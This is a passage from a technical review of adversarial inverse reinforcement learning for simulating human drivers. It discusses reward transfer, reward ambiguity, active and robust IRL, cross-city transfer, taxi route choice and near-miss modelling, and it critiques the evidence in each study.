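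$$r = -\left[\left(\frac{v - v_{\text{des}}}{v_{\max}}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{g - g_{\text{des}}}{g_{\min}}\right)^2\right]$$

Here v_des and g_des are the desired speed and gap, v_max is 11 m/s and g_min is 25 metres. A driver who keeps exactly to the desired speed and gap scores 0, and any departure from them lowers the score.

The baselines were BC, a traffic version of GAIL called MA-GAIL, and DeepIRL, which is maximum entropy IRL with a neural network. DeepIRL could not handle the full range of situations, so the researchers grouped them into 64 states. The table gives the average true reward per vehicle.

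| Method | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | Gudang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original limits* | | | | |
| Expert | −0.060 | −0.052 | −0.062 | −0.065 |
| PS-AIRL | −0.173 | −0.203 | −0.201 | −0.161 |
| *New limits, old policy* | | | | |
| BC | −0.406 | −0.322 | −0.336 | −0.681 |
| PS-AIRL | −0.448 | −0.254 | −0.321 | −0.598 |
| *New limits, new policy trained on learned reward* | | | | |
| PS-AIRL | −0.384 | −0.192 | −0.248 | −0.161 |
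| MA-GAIL | −0.483 | −0.243 | −0.337 | −0.175 |
| DeepIRL | −0.586 | −0.288 | −0.362 | −0.369 |

Training a new policy on the PS-AIRL reward gave the best score at all four sites. Compared with keeping the old PS-AIRL policy, it reduced the penalty by 14% to 24% at the three junctions and by 73% in Gudang. These results include no measure of spread.

The Gudang result is weaker evidence for the learned reward than it looks. MA-GAIL's training signal, which isn't meant to be a reward, produced a new policy that scored −0.175, equivalent to 97% of the improvement PS-AIRL achieved over its old policy. Most of the benefit there seems to come from training under the new limits, with almost any sensible signal. PS-AIRL's advantage over MA-GAIL was clearer at the junctions, where its penalties were 20% to 26% smaller.

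Zheng and colleagues don't include a policy trained on the true reward under the new limits, so the table has no equivalent of the ant's 315.5. We can still estimate how far the new policies fell short, because the change only loosened the limits. The cars could still drive exactly as the expert did before and score about −0.06. The retrained PS-AIRL cars' penalties ranged from 2.5 times that size in Gudang to 6.4 times at the first junction, where the penalty was also more than twice PS-AIRL's before the change.

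The researchers knew the true reward, so they could compare the learned reward with it, a check that most driving studies lack. They plotted the learned reward at the first junction for different speeds and gaps. Like the true reward, it was higher for fast driving at a safe distance and lower for slow driving or a small gap. MA-GAIL's signal did not reflect the safe gap.

But the artificial expert was also designed to satisfy the method's main assumption, that the reward depends only on the situation. Human drivers may also care about how hard they accelerate. If their car can't accelerate at more than 2 m/s², their driving doesn't show whether they would want to. A reward based only on speed and gap would encourage the new car to use its full 5 m/s² whenever that brought it closer to the desired speed, even if a person would find it uncomfortable.

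Only a separate imitation test used real human driving, recorded on Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles. PS-AIRL's position error there was 681.5 metres, about half that of conventional car-following models but far too large to suggest that the model had captured how these people drove. Even if the reward learned in this test transferred successfully, that would be little evidence about human preferences.

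No later study appears to have retrained simulated drivers on an AIRL reward after changing the vehicles or the traffic. Konstantinidis and colleagues, for example, use the learned signal to train a policy, then test the policy rather than the signal itself. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city, which is still an open question for AIRL on real traffic.

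### Choosing between rewards that fit equally well

If several rewards explain the recordings equally well but lead to different driving in a new car, a method needs some way to choose between them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) distinguishes methods by how they choose. Best-case methods take any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Worst-case methods look for the policy with the smallest loss under the least favourable reward that fits. Average-case methods minimise the average loss over the rewards that fit.

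The recordings from the two-lane road show that the driver's total preference for choosing right is 0.9, but not how much of it comes from being in the right lane and how much from the choice itself. Suppose the reward for being in the right lane is between 0 and 1. If the car's controls are reversed, a driver whose lane reward is 0 should always choose right, and one whose lane reward is 1 should always choose left (ignoring the randomness bonus). A best-case method could return either policy. A worst-case method would choose left or right with equal probability at every step, which limits the possible loss but isn't the best policy for either driver.

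A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the reward centroid. The set of rewards that fit the demonstrations is unbounded, so they have to limit it to compute the centroid. A common choice is to allow every reward between −1 and 1. They show that this choice favours some policies over others even before any demonstrations are considered, so they limit the values and advantages instead.

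Under the maximum causal entropy model, the centroid is then log π, up to a rescaling that doesn't matter. Cao and colleagues show that every reward that fits equals log π plus terms that depend on an arbitrary function v. The limits on v are symmetric around zero, so −v is allowed whenever v is, and the extra terms cancel in the average.

The centroid is therefore easy to estimate from just the recorded frequency of each action, without a simulator. But log π is also the entangled reward that, as shown earlier, sends a car with reversed controls to the left lane. In Lazzati and Metelli's grid-world simulations, where the new environment reversed the direction of every move, the policies also tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions.

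They acknowledge that Fu and colleagues found this reward unreliable in new environments, but defend it as minimising the average error when we know nothing else. On the two-lane road, knowing nothing else means giving equal weight to two drivers, one who values being in the right lane at 1 and another who values it at −1 but gets a reward of 1.8 for choosing it. Most people would find the first driver far more plausible, since the second keeps choosing a lane they dislike being in. We usually know something about drivers, and a state-only reward is one way to use that knowledge, even if it is too strict for preferences such as comfort.

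### Asking for more informative demonstrations

Researchers can collect demonstrations that rule out some of the rewards instead of choosing between them. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learning algorithm choose the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration. They suggest a driving simulator as a possible use because road conditions are easy to change there and a skilled driver's time is expensive.

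The algorithm first cycles through all the available dynamics until it has a rough estimate of the reward. For each set of dynamics, it then calculates how sensitive the best policy is to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It takes the next demonstration from the dynamics where this sensitivity is greatest compared with what earlier demonstrations have revealed.

In the lane example, another drive with normal controls would only measure the known total of 0.9 more precisely. A drive with reversed controls would measure the reward for choosing right minus 0.9 times the reward for being in the right lane. The two measurements together determine both rewards, so the algorithm would choose the drive with reversed controls.

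Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds of demonstrations, the loss from using the learned reward is roughly proportional to 1/n, and that this rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. For dynamics outside the available set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the expert gives. In their experiments, their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

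The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert acts optimally for the same reward in every setting, apart from a known amount of randomness. If the expert performs worse than assumed, an error proportional to the shortfall remains. This matters for human drivers because the most informative dynamics may also be the least familiar. Someone driving a car with reversed controls for the first time will make many mistakes, and the algorithm could treat them as preferences.

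### When the simulator differs from the road

In Fu and colleagues' tests, the dynamics changed only after AIRL had learned the reward. With recorded traffic, the dynamics differ from the start, because the demonstrations come from real roads but the policy trains in a simulator with simplified vehicles, where the surrounding traffic may not react as human drivers would.

Viano, Huang and colleagues study this problem for maximum causal entropy IRL in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020). Their learner sees how often the expert visited each state but can train only under its own dynamics. Suppose drivers on an icy road always try to stay in their lane but slide out of it 5% of the time. A learner on a dry road never slides, so to match the recorded frequencies it has to leave the lane on purpose 5% of the time, and the inferred reward has to encourage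 this.

Viano and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, d$$

Here R_max is the largest absolute value of the true reward in any state, and d is the largest difference between the two dynamics, measured by adding up the absolute differences in probability across all next states. If 5% of the outcomes change, d is 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the limit on the loss is 9, while a driver who always stays in the right lane of the two-lane road collects 10. So even with a small mismatch, the limit guarantees very little, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

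To remedy this, Viano and colleagues add an opponent during training. With a fixed probability, the opponent takes control for one step and makes the worst possible move. In the icy-road example, an opponent that acts 5% of the time accounts for all the slides, so the learner can match the recordings without ever choosing to leave its lane. After training, the learner drives without the opponent. Viano and colleagues prove that the right opponent removes the loss completely for a simple problem with this structure.

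Viano and colleagues also tested the method on grid worlds in which up to 20% of the expert's moves ended on a random square. The standard method got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one stayed close to a policy trained on the true reward. But the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one when the mismatch was small, because it was too cautious. The opponent's strength therefore has to suit the size of the mismatch. They suggest setting it from a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics, which in traffic would mean measuring how far the simulator's cars and drivers differ from real ones.

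## How do the learned drivers cope with unfamiliar roads and destinations?

On roads it was not trained on, the best AIRL driver still rarely crashes, but it matches the recorded drivers much less closely than on familiar roads. There is far less evidence about dangerous situations, bad weather and automated cars.

Most of this evidence comes from policy transfer, in which researchers run the trained policy unchanged in a new environment. This is much cheaper than retraining on the learned reward, but the policy can use only what it learned elsewhere. How demanding the test is depends on what has changed:

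| What is new | Tests of AIRL |
|---|---|
| The drivers and the moment, at a known site | The 2025 tests on held-back recordings, described earlier |
| The site, and sometimes the country | One test, from mostly German recordings to sites in three countries |
| The destination, on a known road network | One study of taxi routes in Shanghai |
| One car's behaviour, such as an automated car's | Illustrative examples |
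| Dangerous encounters | Models trained on near misses, but not transferred to them |
| Bad weather | Apparently none |

The first row is the easiest test. In both of their 2025 papers, Konstantinidis and colleagues held back 30% of the recordings from each site for the final test, so the models were tested on new traffic at sites whose kerbs, lanes and junctions were already in the training data.

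### From German roads to China and the United States

In December 2025, Konstantinidis and colleagues also ran a harder test. They trained models on the DeepScenario recordings, which come mostly from Germany, and tested them on INTERACTION, which covers Germany, China and the United States. The table compares these models with ones trained on INTERACTION itself. Figures are averages over seven training runs, and arrows point from familiar to unfamiliar sites.

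| Model | FDE | Collided | Off-track |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC, new network | 10.28 → 15.62 m | 13.98 → 19.69% | 9.65 → 13.95% |
| AIRL, simple older network | 10.12 → 15.22 m | 0.57 → 6.47% | 0.30 → 6.89% |
| AIRL, graph-based network, fixed bonus | 8.51 → 16.05 m | 1.38 → 5.54% | 0.36 → 4.12% |
| AIRL, graph-based network, adaptive bonus | 9.05 → 14.44 m | 0.70 → 3.24% | 0.30 → 3.89% |
| AIRL, small new network | 8.78 → 14.26 m | 0.40 → 0.81% | 0.32 → 1.49% |
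| AIRL, new network | 8.34 → 12.62 m | 0.38 → 0.51% | 0.30 → 1.11% |

The best model's collision rate rose only from 0.38% to 0.51%, a change smaller than the standard deviation between training runs. However, its off-track rate almost quadrupled, and its position error rose by half, to about 12.5 metres.

A transferred driver may, for example, wait when local people would take a gap, which is safe but leaves it well behind the recorded car. Assuming constant velocity gives an error of 17.44 metres on INTERACTION. The best model's error is 9.1 metres lower than that at familiar sites and 4.8 metres lower at unfamiliar ones, so it keeps about half of its advantage, compared with a quarter for the cloned model.

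Both networks were trained with AIRL, so reward inference can't explain why the new one transferred better than the graph-based one. The survival bonus explains part of the gap, since the graph-based model collided less often with the adaptive bonus than with the fixed one. But even with the adaptive bonus, its collision rate was 3.24%, six times the new network's. Size doesn't explain the gap either. A small version of the new network collided in only 0.81% of cases, with 60,000 parameters to the graph-based network's 146,000.

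Konstantinidis and colleagues credit the instance-centred encoding described earlier, in which a short piece of kerb from an American junction looks much like one from a German junction, and only the arrangement is new. This is plausible, but the new network also combines the encoded objects differently, and the researchers didn't test the effect of changing only the encoding. The encoding isn't enough to make a driver safe, since the cloned model had the same network and still collided in almost 20% of cases.

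The test also can't isolate the effect of a change of country, because its figures pool all 11 INTERACTION sites, including the German ones. The datasets differ in their mix of road users too, with pedestrians and cyclists making up 44% of the tracks in DeepScenario and 4% in INTERACTION. The researchers had chosen a much lower reward target for DeepScenario than for INTERACTION. If they kept those targets here, the transferred models also had a weaker incentive to survive, which may account for some of the extra failures.

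### What changes with the city

The AIRL models never had to adapt to driving on the left, because traffic in Germany, China and the United States keeps right. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a move from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left, but they used behavioural cloning and self-play, not AIRL.

A policy cloned from Boston recordings and run unchanged in Singapore reached its goal 42% of the time. A policy cloned from the same number of Singapore scenarios reached it only 55% of the time, so the change of city does not account for most of the failures. When a policy was moved from Singapore to Boston, the effect of the driving side was easy to see. In one example, the car kept to the left and hit an oncoming car head-on.

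NOMAD takes the Boston policy and continues training it by self-play on a map of Singapore. The hand-written reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 each for colliding or leaving the road, and a further penalty keeps the policy close to the original one. The success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on when training stopped, and the share of drives that failed by leaving the road fell from 36% to under 1%. Self-play on Boston's roads helped much less in Singapore. Self-play on the Singapore map without any human data produced cars that almost always arrived but drove less like people.

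Much of the difference between the two cities therefore seems to lie in the road layout, which a developer can get from a map, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map doesn't capture local driving culture. An AIRL driver could continue training on a new map, but its discriminator would still compare it with drivers from the old city. Rahmani and colleagues also warn that learned rewards may not transfer between road layouts or traffic densities.

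More varied training data can help. In *V-Max* (2025), reinforcement learning agents trained on either the Waymo or the nuPlan dataset did worse on the other, while an agent trained on both was competitive on both.

*Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to separate culture from the rest of driving. Its method first learns a shared "driving archetype", which predicts the discounted totals of driving features that will follow each action. It then learns a set of weights on those totals for each culture. If cultures differ only in the weights, a small amount of local data should be enough to adapt. But the totals also depend on how the driver behaves after the action. If people in one city brake later than people in another, the totals will differ, and new weights can only partly correct for that.

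### New destinations on a known network

In the tests so far, the simulated cars received a route or a goal. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) used AIRL to predict the route itself. Ziebart and colleagues had already predicted routes for taxis in Pittsburgh with an earlier method.

The data came from 10,609 taxis in Shanghai over six days in 2015. The researchers kept only trips with a passenger and at least 15 road links, because about 80% of shorter trips took the shortest path. This left 24,470 trips on a network of 712 links. Routes varied a good deal even between the same two places. In one case, 59 trips followed 12 routes.

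At each link, the simulated driver chooses one of up to eight directions. With the ordinary AIRL reward, which depends only on the link and the direction, some drivers drove in loops and never arrived. Zhao and Liang therefore made the reward and the policy depend on the context of the trip. The most important part of this context describes the shortest path to the destination, including its length, number of turns and road types. They measured accuracy partly by edit distance, which is roughly the share of links that must change to turn a predicted route into the closest real one. It was 0.23 with the destination features and 0.83 without them.

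Transport planners usually predict routes with discrete choice models, which score each option and assign higher probabilities to options with higher scores. Zhao and Liang compared AIRL with three of these models. Two predict which of the five shortest paths a driver will take. The third, recursive logit, predicts the route link by link and closely resembles maximum entropy IRL. AIRL, GAIL and BC all predicted routes significantly better than these models, and AIRL did best on every measure.

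The comparison with GAIL is close to the direct test that the studies of steering and braking lack, because both methods used the same policy network and the data came from people. AIRL was consistently better, though not by a large margin. This is some evidence that AIRL's form of discriminator helps, at least for choosing streets.

Zhao and Liang tested transfer using only destinations that had not appeared in the training data. AIRL was again the most accurate. It beat the discrete choice models with only 100 training trips, and did almost as well with 1,000 trips as with 10,000. BC did much worse than the other models with 100 or 1,000 trips, but with 10,000 it did about as well as AIRL, so AIRL's main advantage here was that it needed less data.

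This is a fairly mild test of transfer. The streets were the same as in training, and the model describes a destination only by features such as the remaining distance and number of turns, so a new destination three kilometres and four turns away has much the same features as many old ones. The researchers leave new networks and new cities to future work, but they closed one link and ran the trained model on the changed network without retraining it. The detours it predicted looked sensible, but there were no recordings of real drivers facing that closure to compare them with.

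Zhao and Liang also examined the learned reward with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raises or lowers a model's output. A shorter distance to the destination raised the reward most. Main roads and driving straight also raised it. Turns lowered it, and left turns mattered more than right turns. This makes sense in a city with right-hand traffic, where turning left often means waiting for oncoming cars.

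These findings are plausible, but the largest effect may not reflect a preference. A driver's expected future reward normally rises near the destination because less of the trip remains. The learned reward can include that rise, since it depends on the action and on features of the neighbouring links. It would then be high near the destination even if the driver cared only about a short trip. The effect of left turns is also ambiguous, because drivers may dislike the turn itself or only the wait, and the model has no traffic information to distinguish these. If a new traffic light removed the wait, the learned reward might wrongly predict that drivers would keep avoiding the turn.

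### Reacting to an automated car's plan

An automated car has to predict how other drivers would respond to its actions. If it predicts their paths before planning its own, it treats those paths as fixed. In dense traffic, it then expects no other car to make room for it to merge, so it may stop. This is known as the freezing robot problem.

In February 2025, Konstantinidis and colleagues used AIRL drivers to make predictions that depend on the automated car's plan, which they call conditional prediction. It works as follows:

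1. Choose a candidate plan for the automated car.
2. Start a simulation from the current traffic situation.
3. At each step of 0.2 seconds, move the automated car along its plan and let the learned policy control all the other cars.
4. Repeat the simulation with other plans and compare the results.

The other cars respond only to what the automated car has done so far, so they can't make way for a manoeuvre before it begins. The plan can also change during the simulation, for example if another driver slows down to let the automated car in. The simulation gives each of the other cars a route, but on a real road the system would first have to estimate where they are heading.

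The evidence for the method consists of illustrative examples. In the all-way stop described earlier, the simulations with and without one car's braking looked similar for the first two seconds and then diverged, while cars with no reason to react drove much the same in both. Konstantinidis and colleagues wrote the alternative plans by hand and didn't measure how accurate the conditional predictions were. The "automated" car was an ordinary recorded vehicle, so the example doesn't show how people treat a car they know is automated.

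Rahmani and colleagues point out that imitation-based agents may match recorded driving and still respond implausibly when someone intervenes. In recordings, a driver who brakes at a junction usually has a reason that others can see, such as a car already crossing. An automated car might brake because its sensors have misread a shadow. Nearby drivers might then hesitate, sound their horns or pull out around it, and the recordings would contain few examples of such reactions.

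The survival bonus may lead the simulated drivers to give way more readily than people do, which could make the predictions too optimistic. An automated car that relied on these predictions might push into a gap that a real driver would close. The existing examples are too few to show whether this happens.

### Near misses, crashes and bad weather

Adversarial training tends to miss rare events. Suppose one recorded step in 1,000 comes from a dangerous encounter, and the learned drivers never get into one but otherwise drive exactly like people. Given equal numbers of recorded and simulated steps, even a perfect discriminator would classify only 50.05% of them correctly. Training would seem to have succeeded, although the encounters that matter most for safety testing were missing. The survival bonus makes this worse by discouraging the policy from entering situations in which it might crash.

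Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving*, address this imbalance without AIRL. They first train a driver by imitation and then use reinforcement learning to adjust its path. The reward depends on five measures of an encounter: the time to collision and the closing speed when the driver starts to change speed, the same two when the driver stops changing speed, and the time in between. At an American intersection from INTERACTION, the driver's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the recorded distributions was 40% to 87% lower than a leading traffic model's, depending on the measure.

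Some improvement was to be expected, because the reward uses the same five measures as the test. The reward is also highest for the most common values. If 30% of recorded encounters had a time to collision of about four seconds and 2% had one below one second, the reward would be 15 times as high for the first kind as for the second. By itself, this would make the rare encounters even rarer. Hu and colleagues limit the size of the adjustments and add a bonus for randomness, which should reduce the effect. When they moved their model to a different intersection, it still needed recordings from the new site, but a single pass through them brought it close to the results of full training.

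Their model also hides vehicles that the driver couldn't see, such as those behind a lorry. The AIRL drivers of Konstantinidis and colleagues, by contrast, can respond to any vehicle within their observation radius, even a hidden one, so the simulation leaves out one of the ways people get into danger.

The near-miss studies described earlier apply AIRL to dangerous encounters. *Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses* gives one reason for this, which is that conventional traffic simulators are poorly suited to studying safety because their rules tend to avoid collisions. In *Multiagent modeling of pedestrian-vehicle conflicts using Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Nasernejad, Sayed and Alsaleh (2022) used recorded near misses between pedestrians and vehicles in China. Their multi-agent model predicted evasive actions and post-encroachment times better than a single-agent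 one. For motorcyclists and pedestrians, however, Andrade Lanzaro found that even a single-agent model predicted post-encroachment time reasonably well.

All of these models learned from near misses, so they show that AIRL can reproduce dangerous encounters when it has examples of them, but not what a driver trained on ordinary traffic would do in its first emergency. A simulator has to rely on such a driver if its recordings contain few or no emergencies.

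Crashes are even harder to learn from. The INTERACTION test recordings contain none, so they can't show how people brake or swerve in the last second before an impact. We therefore can't check whether a person would have crashed in the same way as a simulated car.

Modelling driving in bad weather would require a different simulator as well as different recordings. Konstantinidis and colleagues simulate cars with a kinematic model, which assumes that the tyres never slip, so the cars would corner on ice exactly as they do on a dry road. The drivers' observations don't include the weather either. Models of route choice are easier to extend to bad weather because they don't involve tyre grip. Zhao and Liang suggest adding the weather to the context of each trip but haven't yet tested this.
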